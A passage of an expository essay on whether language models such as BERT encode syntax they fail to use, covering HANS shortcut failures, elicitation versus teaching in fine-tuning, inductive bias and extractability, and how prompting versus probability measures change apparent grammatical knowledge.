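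BERT's errors on one kind of valid pair with a relative clause are further evidence for this shortcut. "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" implies "The judges saw the athlete", which reverses the nouns, and BERT rejected 24% of such pairs, up from 2%. But the shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because BERT also became much better at rejecting pairs that keep the nouns in order, such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" and "The banker called the tourists".

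Min and colleagues suggest that passives may be a case of representational inadequacy. That is possible, but the result is weak evidence for it if the added pairs were misleading about passives. Training on 1,215 pairs with passive sentences didn't help either, leaving accuracy on the invalid passives at 1%. In those pairs, though, the passive was in the hypothesis, while in HANS it is in the premise.

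The swaps also did little for the subsequence cases, where accuracy rose from 5% to 23%. BERT still usually labeled "The managers near the scientist shouted" as implying "The scientist shouted". Goldberg's agreement tests suggest that pretrained BERT can find the subject in such sentences, so poor transfer doesn't necessarily mean that BERT lacks the syntax. McCoy and colleagues used more training examples, with more variety, and these had more effect. When they withheld subsequence cases with a relative clause after the subject from training, BERT got 93% of them right, compared with 13% after the swaps.

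### Whether fine-tuning teaches or reveals

A sceptic could object that fine-tuning always puts new information into a model. On this view, the repaired BERT understands the role of syntax because Min and colleagues taught it, and its success is not evidence of what it understood before the fine-tuning.

The small number of added examples partly answers this, but it is small only relative to the whole dataset. A simple negation rule explains all but 128 of MNLI's counterexamples to the overlap rule. Adding 405 more like those 128 roughly quadruples their number, though it barely changes the size of the dataset. This fits the Missed Connection Hypothesis rather well, since it attributes the failure to the scarcity of such examples. But the added pairs also gave BERT a good deal of new evidence about the task.

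A model can learn a rule from a few examples because it already has the concepts the rule requires, or because the rule is simple. ESIM probably closed the numerical gap with 100 examples because the rule was simple. Learning from a few examples is therefore not enough to show that a model already had the concepts. The most useful additional evidence is transfer to constructions that the added examples don't cover, because a rule that fits only those examples is less likely to transfer.

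Failure to transfer is less informative. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 pairs from the inference dataset SNLI and 700 edited copies with different labels. When all the edits inserted words, the model scored 79% on other insertions, compared with 75% for a model trained on the same number of unedited pairs. But it scored only 55% on edits involving negation, compared with 69% for the other model. RoBERTa was capable of doing better on negation, because it did so after training on unedited pairs. Joshi and He explain that if the edits change only one of the features that determine the answer, the others can look irrelevant.

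Controls such as the scrambled sentences help to identify which part of the added training examples mattered. The most direct way to answer the sceptic would be to give the same examples to a network that had not been pretrained. If it improved as much as BERT on the untrained constructions, the improvement must have come from the examples. Min and colleagues did not run this comparison. McCoy and colleagues' results for ESIM come closest, though they used about twenty times as many added examples as Min and colleagues' largest set. Those results support the pretraining explanation for relative clauses but not for swaps.

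Another option is to supply the missing information directly. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) gave models an abstract meaning representation of each sentence, which is a graph of its events and participants. Models fine-tuned on the sentences alone labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs "entailment", and those that also received the graphs labelled about 87% that way. The correct share is 50%, and the graphs did not improve generalisation to HANS. This suggests that supplying information about roles isn't enough when a model can mostly fit the training examples without it, although the models may also have had trouble reading the graphs.

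### Measuring how much a model had to learn

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much useful information a model takes from its fine-tuning data. It builds on the code lengths that Voita and Titov used for probes, except that the model being fine-tuned now predicts each label itself. Excess description length (EDL) adds up how much worse these predictions are than those of the finished model:

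$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss, in bits, on label $y_i$ just before it trains on example $i$, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose two models each train on 100 yes-or-no labels. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and both finish at 0.1 bits. If the first model reaches this final loss after 4 labels, its EDL is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 bits. If the second needs 50 labels, its EDL is 45 bits, which means it had to learn far more to reach the same loss.

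The measure also shows why a single example can have a large effect. If a model assigns a 99.9% probability to a swapped pair being an entailment, a label to the contrary carries about 10 bits of information. A model that learned two rules in pretraining may need only one such example to switch between them, while a model that hasn't yet formed the right rule needs many more.

Donoway and colleagues expect each extra training example to contribute less than the one before when fine-tuning elicits an existing ability. When fine-tuning teaches a new ability, the contribution per example may rise at first, because the model has to see several parts of the task before it can generalise. They report this pattern across several families of models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. With randomly permuted labels, EDL fell almost to zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn.

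Their most persuasive test varied what the model knew beforehand and kept the later task the same, which is close to the comparison that the BERT experiments lack. After a model had learned a skill such as multiplication, learning a related task looked like elicitation and required less information by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

EDL doesn't measure what kind of rule a model has learned, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge. A model that learned the three rules for the numerical test could have a low EDL without any hidden ability in arithmetic. EDL is most useful alongside tests that a model can't pass by using the shortcut.

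### Light fine-tuning of large models

Work on larger models often finds that very little training is enough to elicit an ability. *Bits That Count* uses EDL and concludes that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. A few bits from a single example can sometimes elicit much of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. A hundred 32-bit weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, so they can't contain much of the knowledge that the improved answers draw on.

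*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes a similar argument in terms of program length. For many complex tasks, a short program can perform well only if it can call on a pretrained model. Such a program is often only kilobytes long.

In mathematics, *LIMO* (2025) elicited complex reasoning with a small set of carefully chosen worked solutions, though it was usually assumed that this would take more than 100,000 examples. It attributes the result to knowledge the model acquired in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) got a large improvement from one problem, and argues that one problem adds almost no knowledge. But in reinforcement learning the model attempts the problem many times and is rewarded for successful attempts, so it receives much more feedback than the phrase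 "one example" suggests.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain how a big gain can come from abilities that were already there. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result for two answers $a$ and $b$ is

$$\log \frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a) - R(b)}{\beta}$$

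where $p_0$ is an answer's probability before training, $q$ is its probability afterwards and $R$ is its reward. Suppose that a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 90% of the time. The first term on the right is then about −4.5. If the right answer earns one more point of reward and $\beta$ is 0.2, the second term is 5, and the right answer becomes the more likely of the two. An answer with a probability of zero could never catch up this way.

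Li and Liu count a gain as elicitation if the original model could practically have produced the behaviour, for instance within a reasonable number of attempts, and as creation if training made that possible. A higher score alone doesn't show which happened. Their criterion works better for models that generate long answers than for BERT. BERT can always produce either label, so what matters is whether it can choose the label for the right reason.

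*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier findings that models learn the format and style of an answer from as few as 100 examples, while their reasoning keeps improving well beyond that number. Early gains may therefore be mostly in format, but they can look like a hidden ability to reason on a test that scores only the final answer.

Fine-tuning also doesn't repair every failure in language. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) tested whether models understand constructions, which are sentence patterns that carry a meaning of their own. In "She hammered the metal flat", for example, the pattern itself conveys that the hammering made the metal flat. Llama-3.1-8B still generalised poorly after fine-tuning on inference examples built around such patterns. The model may lack some of the relevant concepts,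 but Joshi and He's results are a reason not to infer that from poor transfer alone.

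## Why a model prefers a shortcut to syntax it already encodes

After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT usually relies on word overlap, even though pretraining has already taught it much of the syntax it needs to do better. A correct rule fits the training data at least as well as the overlap rule, so part of the explanation must lie in how the model learns.

Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 will probably expect 16, because doubling is a natural rule. But adding 2, then 4, then 6 fits just as well and gives 14. A learner's inductive bias is its preference among rules that fit its training data equally well. Every learner needs one, because otherwise it would have no reason to expect 16 over any other number.

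A network's inductive bias comes partly from its design, and much of the rest can come from earlier training. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that a pretrained network can have entirely different biases from one trained from scratch. So pretraining can help with a later task by teaching the network syntax and also by making it more likely to use syntax when it learns something new. BERT may have learned a lot of syntax in pretraining but gained much less of a tendency to use it.

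### Which rule a model picks when two fit

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the two effects separately in *Learning Which Features Matter*. Their dataset, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), has 20 tasks in which a model sorts sentences into two classes. Each task pairs one of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form, with one of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the".

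In the training sentences the two features always occur together, so either one predicts the label. The test sentences separate them. This is a simplified version of one task:

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form | Contains "the" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training | Some cats who are eating mice purr | No | No | 0 |
| Test | Some cats who eat mice are purring | Yes | No | 1 |
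| Test | The cats who are eating mice purr | No | Yes | 0 |

A model that learned the syntactic rule gets both test sentences right, while one that learned to look for "the" gets both wrong. The linguistic bias score is the correlation between a model's answers and the labels given by the syntactic rule. It is 1 if the model always follows the syntactic rule, −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it favours neither. A model that follows the syntactic rule on 75% of the sentences, with its errors evenly spread over the two classes, scores 0.5.

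Warstadt and colleagues tested 13 RoBERTa models. They pretrained 12 of them, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The other was the publicly released model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

A model's choice between two features shows a preference only if the model can detect both, so Warstadt and colleagues also ran nine control tasks, each with a single feature. Most models did almost perfectly on these, even with sentences from new templates. The exceptions were models pretrained on less than 100 million words, which did poorly on two of the linguistic features. The researchers left out the results of any model that had failed the relevant control.

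Only the public version had a consistent linguistic bias on the ambiguous tasks, and even it often adopted the surface rule. Warstadt and colleagues then used inoculation, replacing up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the syntactic rule. The table shows how many of the 10,000 sentences they had to replace before the syntactic rule began to prevail.

| Words of pretraining | Disambiguating sentences needed |
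|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Shift already under way with none |

These totals cover all the tasks, and individual tasks varied. In one, the label depended on either an irregular past-tense verb or the use of title case. The public version needed only 10 disambiguating sentences in 10,000 to learn the rule about verbs, while the versions trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. Results also depended on the surface feature. Most models ignored sentence length in favour of the linguistic feature, but they strongly preferred title case.

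A model can learn to detect a linguistic feature long before it tends to rely on it. BERT was pretrained on 3.3 billion words, which is between the 1 billion at which the surface bias was still clear and the 30 billion at which it had weakened. However, the control tasks fine-tuned models on thousands of unambiguous sentences, so they show that a model could readily learn a feature, but not that it had the feature beforehand. The public version had also trained on news and web pages, so the variety of its text, as well as the amount, may have helped weaken the bias. Warstadt and colleagues expect inference to require even more pretraining than these tasks, because it combines syntax with meaning and knowledge of the world.

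### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which rule a model will learn. They proposed that it depends on two things. Extractability is how easily the model can learn to detect a feature, and evidence is the share of training examples in which the shortcut feature occurs without the correct one. They measured extractability by description length (MDL), as Voita and Titov did for probes. For a shortcut feature $s$ and a correct feature $t$,

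$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{MDL}(s)}{\text{MDL}(t)}$$

A value above 1 means that the correct feature is the easier one to detect.

Their first experiment used a small network with no pretraining and sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut feature was always the presence of the number 2. In one task, the correct feature was the presence of the number 1. The labels took 360 bits for the shortcut and 290 for the correct feature, a ratio of about 1.2. In another task, the correct feature was that the first number equalled the last. Its labels took about 398,000 bits, compared with 370 for the shortcut, which is a ratio of about 0.001. (Sending those labels with no classifier at all would have taken only 200,000 bits, but the classifiers trained on the small early batches overfitted and made confident mistakes.)

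Lovering and colleagues started with 200,000 sequences in which the two features always went together. They then replaced some with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the correct feature. With 200 counterexamples, or 0.1% of the data, the network learned the rule about the number 1 perfectly, but it failed to learn the rule about the first and last numbers even when a large share of the sequences were counterexamples.

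They then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 (another Google model) to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In one of the 20 datasets, every grammatical training sentence had a singular noun just before the verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". A counterexample was "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman", which also has a singular noun there but is ungrammatical.

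For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples that gave a model a nearly perfect score. The easier the correct feature was relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the correct feature was the easier one, the models learned it without any counterexamples.

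BERT may score well on probes but badly on HANS because its MNLI training offers an easier feature than syntax. A probe for who did what to whom trains on labels for exactly that, so it has no easier feature to use instead. On the MNLI pairs where word overlap applies, it predicts the label almost as well as a correct rule does, and it is probably easier to detect. BERT can therefore get nearly all of those pairs right without learning to use the roles it encodes.

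Lovering and colleagues did not measure extractability on MNLI, so applying their result to HANS is an extrapolation. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause. One test would be to train a model on parsing first, which should make syntax easier to extract, and see whether it then needs fewer counterexamples. Their measure also let all the model's weights change, whereas an ordinary probe leaves them fixed. It therefore comes close to measuring how fast the model learns a feature in fine-tuning, so it's not very surprising that it predicts which feature the model learns.

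It is also unclear how much evidence MNLI provides. Its 261 counterexamples to the overlap rule are about 0.07% of the training pairs, which is below the smallest nonzero share that Lovering and colleagues tested. The 405 swapped pairs that Min and colleagues added raised the figure to about 0.17%. But the overlap rule applies to very few MNLI pairs, and the 261 counterexamples are about 11% of those. In Lovering and colleagues' experiments, the shortcut feature occurred in at least half of the training examples, so counterexamples that made up 0.1% of the training set were far less than 11% of the cases where the shortcut applied.

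Extractability is a matter of degree, which complicates the choice between the two hypotheses about BERT. Lovering and colleagues suggest counting a feature as sufficiently encoded only if the model can access it as easily as surface features of the text. By that standard, BERT's representations of who did what to whom could be inadequate even though a probe can read them. The Missed Connection Hypothesis and the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis would then describe much the same situation, in which the syntax is present but too hard to extract.

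### A hundred copies with the same starting point

Extractability after pretraining can't be the whole explanation. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned a hundred copies of BERT from the same pretrained weights, yet the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps and from 4% to 76% on overlap cases with a prepositional phrase. The copies behaved very similarly on MNLI itself, where any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, and all hundred labeled the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly.

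McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI about equally well, and that BERT's inductive bias is too weak to favour one. Small chance differences, such as the order of the training pairs, then determine which solution each copy of BERT reaches. People, by contrast, end up with much the same grammar despite hearing different sentences as children.

The results show that the pretrained weights don't force BERT to fail on swaps. The better copies didn't succeed just by rejecting more pairs. Every copy accepted at least 93% of the valid overlap pairs and at least 99% of the valid passives, in which the two nouns change places just as they do in swaps.

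All the copies began with the same syntax, but each may have learned a different way of judging implication, so we can't conclude that the copies with low scores have a hidden ability to judge swaps. Success on swaps also did not carry over to passives.

### Separate regions of the loss landscape

Later work found that the better and worse copies differ in a systematic way. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the same hundred copies by mapping their loss landscape. In this picture, every possible setting of a network's weights is a location, the network's error there is the height of the ground, and training moves downhill. To see what lies between two copies with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they mixed the weights in different proportions:

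$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If the error stays low from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$, the copies lie in the same valley. If it rises in between, a ridge separates them.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that did best on misleading overlap cases with the five that did worst. They found a ridge of higher error on ordinary MNLI pairs between a good copy and a bad one, but none between two good copies or two bad ones. Good and bad copies score almost the same on those ordinary pairs.

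When all hundred copies were sorted into two clusters, the smaller cluster behaved as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. The larger one took more account of structure and did better on overlap cases, but tended to do worse where the constituent heuristic misleads. Many of its copies therefore used a different shortcut, one that requires knowing where a clause begins and ends.

Longer training might not help. In a similar experiment with paraphrases, copies near the edge of the worse cluster sometimes drifted towards the better one as training continued, but copies near the middle became more firmly part of the worse cluster.

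Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers in which the copies differ. They attached the early layers of one copy to the late layers of another and tested the combination on MNLI. Exchanging early layers barely reduced accuracy, even between a good copy and a bad one. Accuracy fell significantly only when the copies were of different kinds and were joined more than three quarters of the way up.

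The good and bad copies seem to process sentences in much the same way until the last few layers. This fits the idea that the bad copies encode syntax they fail to use, but it isn't strong evidence, because all the copies started with the same early layers and fine-tuning on MNLI mostly changes the top ones. Also, even the good copies got at most about half of the misleading overlap cases right.

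### Rules learned from a prompt

Newer models can learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, without any change to their weights. These examples can be as ambiguous as training data, a problem for in-context learning that *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) tested in two versions of GPT-3. Each version saw sixteen examples that fit two rules, then cases where the rules disagree. On MNLI pairs, the basic version tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap. The version further trained to follow instructions preferred to go by whether one sentence implied the other, perhaps because that training had included similar tasks.

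Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the intended rule. The base version followed it on 39.5% of test cases, averaged over several datasets. A written instruction raised this by 1.6 percentage points, while examples that ruled out the other rule raised it by 12.9. The instruction-tuned version started at 59.1% and gained 12.2 points from an instruction and 9.4 from the examples.

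*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) treats in-context learning as a kind of Bayesian inference in which the model infers which task the examples come from. On this view, an inductive bias is a set of prior odds. For example, a model might start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the overlap rule. Examples that fit both rules equally well leave the odds at 9 to 1, however many there are. If each counterexample is nine times as likely under the correct rule as under the overlap rule, the first makes the odds even and the second makes them 9 to 1 in favour of the correct rule.

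In this theory, once the examples distinguish between the tasks, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, down to a limit set by how far the real model departs from ideal inference. The rate depends on the rival task hardest to tell apart from the right one.

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) corrupted some examples in a prompt so that they pointed to a different rule. How much this hurt performance depended on where in the prompt the corrupted examples were, which should make no difference to an ideal reasoner. When the researchers decoded the models' predictions layer by layer, they found strong confidence in both rules in the final layers. They suspect that the models encode both rules but can still fail to settle on the right one.

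*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested several large models on HANS after giving them eight MNLI examples. The table shows percentage accuracy for some of these models, averaged over the three heuristics.

| Model | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 81 |
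| GPT-4 | 97 | 64 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 68 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 |

These models, now several generations old, did far better than BERT usually does after fine-tuning on MNLI, but they still leaned towards "entailment".

Mueller and colleagues also had models turn statements into questions. All eight examples fitted two rules, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front or moving whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the first rule correctly starts the question with "Haven't", while the second, simpler rule starts it with "Have". Models trained on more computer code tended to apply the correct rule more often, and model size explained less of the difference.

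One possible reason is that code is full of nested structures, which may encourage a model to look for nesting in sentences too. The clearest comparison is between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, which is Llama 2 with further training on code. The CodeLlama version tested did significantly better on questions despite being half the size, but it had also had instruction training. On HANS, training on code made no clear difference.

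The variety of the training data may also matter. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes theoretical work by Kawata and colleagues on how a transformer learns to look things up in its context. Their theory predicts that a transformer trained on diverse data learns a general method that searches by content, while one trained on uniform data learns a shortcut based on position, with a sharp switch between the two.

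### Reinforcement learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether the findings of Lovering and colleagues also hold for reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review in a positive tone if the prompt had a certain feature, and in a negative tone if it did not. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of 10. The correct feature was a rating above 6, and the shortcut feature was the word "review" in front of the rating.

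The results were similar. When trained without counterexamples, GPT-2 earned more reward on prompts that separated the two features if the correct feature was relatively easy to extract. In the easiest task, it needed no counterexamples to handle prompts with only the shortcut feature. In three harder tasks, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts.

In the hardest of these, which involved counting spaces, GPT-2 may not have learned the correct feature even with that many counterexamples. Its reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, possibly because it had learned to write something negative every time. GPT-2 is a small model, and Cruz and colleagues left out runs where training failed to produce a good policy, so the pattern may be less regular in practice.

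Recent work on larger models suggests that reinforcement learning depends heavily on what a model already encodes. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared models' internal features before and after training. Reinforcement learning kept most of the original features and added few, whereas supervised fine-tuning added and removed many. If reinforcement learning mainly adjusts how a model uses existing features, how easily the model can extract them should matter a good deal.

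*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that brief training on mathematics mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the boundaries between steps. Training on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, raised accuracy on the harder MATH-500 test by 13 percentage points under strict scoring, which depends on the format of the answer, but by only 3 points under lenient scoring. Better formatting was presumably an easier way to earn reward than better reasoning. But the reward was partly for formatting, so learning it first was not a mistake in the way that relying on word overlap is.

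## How the form of a test hides or reveals knowledge

Training on mathematics can raise a model's score partly by teaching it how to format its answers. The score also depends on how a researcher asks the question and reads off the answer. Whether a model appears to know a rule of grammar can depend on which method the researcher uses.

### One sentence pair, tested twice

"Every child has studied" is grammatical, and "Every child have studied" is not. To find out whether a language model registers the difference, a researcher can compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences. A model that predicts each word from the ones before it gives a sentence of $N$ words the log probability

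$$\log P(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

Suppose the model gives "has" a probability of 2% and "have" a probability of 0.05% after "Every child", and that "studied" is equally likely after either. The grammatical sentence is then 40 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, so the model passes.

The researcher can also ask the model directly, using a prompt that numbers the sentences 1 and 2 and asks for the number of the better English sentence. The researcher then checks whether "1" or "2" has the higher probability as the next word. To pass, the model has to know the grammar, interpret the question, and connect its preference to the right number. It may also lean towards one of the numbers, so researchers usually ask twice, with the sentences in both orders. A model that always answers "1" then gets 50%, even if it knows the rule.

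Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods in six models. Three were versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion weights, and three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Hu and Levy used four tasks, with three prompts for each.

| Task | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large ___" | 606 |
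| Choose between two last words | "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | 395 |
| Judge each sentence alone | "Every child has studied" | 735 pairs |
| Compare two sentences | The same pairs, shown together | 735 pairs |

Reading off the probabilities gave the best results, with a few exceptions on the first two tasks. When asked about grammar, every model that scored above chance did better when shown both sentences at once than when shown one at a time. The probabilities and the models' answers also agreed less as the question moved further from predicting the next word.

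The butterfly sentence is the clearest case because the question is about the most likely next word, which the model computes anyway. If "wings" is less probable after the question than after the bare sentence, the question must have interfered with a prediction the model can make.

Hu and Levy suggest that a model's sentence probabilities correspond to its competence, and its answers to prompts to its performance. Katzir holds that when a language model fails, its competence is at fault. Hu and Levy's distinction partly answers this claim, because the same weights can succeed by one measure and fail by the other. But a sentence's probability is also an output, and it reflects much besides grammar, so it seems better to treat it as evidence about competence than as the competence itself.

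### Why small models suffer most

Developmental psychologists have long worried that young children fail tests because of task demands, such as having to remember the instructions. Turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds a demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the test more difficult. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) predicted that demands would hurt small models more than large ones, much as they hurt younger children more than older ones.

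They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, none of them fine-tuned. For grammar and for predicting the last word of a passage, they compared asking with reading off probabilities. For two kinds of reasoning puzzle, they compared having the model write out an answer with having it choose from a list, where its choice was the option it gave the highest probability. With $a_{\text{low}}$ as accuracy on the less demanding version and $a_{\text{high}}$ as accuracy on the more demanding one, the demand gap is

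$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{a_{\text{low}}}{1-a_{\text{low}}} - \log\frac{a_{\text{high}}}{1-a_{\text{high}}}$$

For example, a small model that gets 80% by the easier method and 50% by the harder one has a gap of about 1.4. A large model with 90% and 80% has a gap of about 0.8. (For the last-word task, the gap was a difference in log probabilities instead.)

The gap tended to shrink as models grew. The trend was statistically significant for predicting words, for completing digit patterns and, narrowly, for grammar. The trend also varied between model families. In the Pythia and OLMo families, asking models about grammar gave results close to chance at every size tested, so the gap changed little with size. Hu and Frank also tested one OLMo model at ten points during training, on digit patterns and word prediction, and found that the less demanding method revealed each ability earlier.

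The exception was a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, and the right answer is $1.50. When the test compared only the right and tempting answers, small models slightly favoured the right ones and large models strongly favoured the tempting ones. But the small models preferred other, stranger answers to both. So their slight preference for the right answers is poor evidence that they could solve the puzzles, and here the less demanding test probably made them look better than they were.

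### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

An argument about whether language models know English grammar showed how much the choice of measure matters. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models (davinci-002, davinci-003 and an early version of ChatGPT) whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight phenomena, and half were ungrammatical. Each model judged every sentence ten times.

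Dentella and colleagues asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical. The models were right 59%, 56% and 57% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Overall, they answered yes to 75% of the questions. Davinci-003 answered yes to 89%, so it was right about nearly all the grammatical sentences and wrong about most of the ungrammatical ones. The models also often changed their answers when asked about the same sentence again. Eighty native speakers did much better on the ungrammatical sentences and answered more consistently. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

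They anticipated the objection that the models might not have understood the question. They replied in part that the software had shown no error warnings, but this is weak evidence, since a model can misinterpret a question without any warning. Their better answer was that if defenders can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, nothing could count against the claim that models have humanlike abilities.

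In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) proposed a different test. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, then checked which of the two the models assigned a higher probability. Davinci-002 and davinci-003 scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where people had scored 47%. People were also more likely to accept a sentence the lower its surprisal was relative to its partner's, with correlations between relative surprisal and acceptance of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

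Some of the supposed errors may also have been matters of opinion. For instance, 43% of the participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical.

Hu and colleagues then put the original question to four models with the same two response options that people had. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci-002, but the two older models still scored near chance. Only the switch to probabilities, not clearer instructions, improved their poor results. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, although the test sentences were online by then and might have been in the training data. Millière, reviewing the exchange, says the original negative results need strong qualification.

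### Whether the favourable measure is the right one

The critics replied that the new measure had changed the task, since people can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. If probability indicated grammaticality, grammatical sentences should fall above some cut-off in probability and ungrammatical ones below it. The best cut-off they found for davinci-002 sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as when the model was asked for its judgments.

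Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, argue that a good model of language should have no such cut-off. They treat a sentence as the result of a message $m$, which is what the speaker means to say, and a variable $g$, which records whether the speaker says it grammatically or makes a slip:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

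Assume that slips are rare, with a probability of about $\epsilon$, and that most slips produce something close to the intended sentence. For a grammatical sentence $s$ and an ungrammatical partner $s'$ that differs by one slip, this gives roughly

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

where $A$ is close to constant. The message contributes the same amount to both, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and what remains is the cost of the slip.

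Suppose that "The dog barks" has a probability of one in a million, "The senator levitates" has a probability of one in 100 billion, and an agreement error makes either sentence a thousand times less likely. Each grammatical sentence is then more probable than its own ungrammatical version. But "The dog bark" has a probability of one in a billion, which makes it 100 times as probable as "The senator levitates". Any probability cut-off that accepts "The senator levitates" will therefore also accept the ungrammatical "The dog bark".

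They tested these ideas on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As expected, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, and differences in probability matched differences in how acceptable people found the sentences. In the English data, the models ranked about 80% of the pairs correctly. When the pairs were broken up, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

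This is a principled reason to compare matched pairs, and it holds whether or not the model does well. A model can also fail the test. One that had learned nothing about agreement would do no better than chance at favouring "has" over "have" after "Every child". This answers the worry about unfalsifiability, but not the critics' point that people can judge single sentences, and a model that can only rank pairs would lack something people have.

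The defence also depends on what the test should measure. Answering questions about grammar is a different skill from knowing the grammar, so a test of grammatical knowledge can leave out the questions. In natural language inference, by contrast, judging whether one sentence implies another is the skill under test. BERT's success at predicting verb forms is evidence that it has some of the knowledge HANS requires, but predicting verb forms isn't a fairer test of inference.

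### Answers, probabilities and internal readouts

A model may seem to know something it can't put into words when its probabilities favor the right sentence in a pair but it answers wrongly when asked. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) examined whether a model's answers draw on its own probabilities at all. They tested 21 openly available models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, on 1,048 sentence pairs, using eight wordings of the question.

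Most models were accurate by both methods but tended to make their errors on different pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. Two methods that are each right on 90% of pairs would agree on 82% of them by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agree on about 87%.

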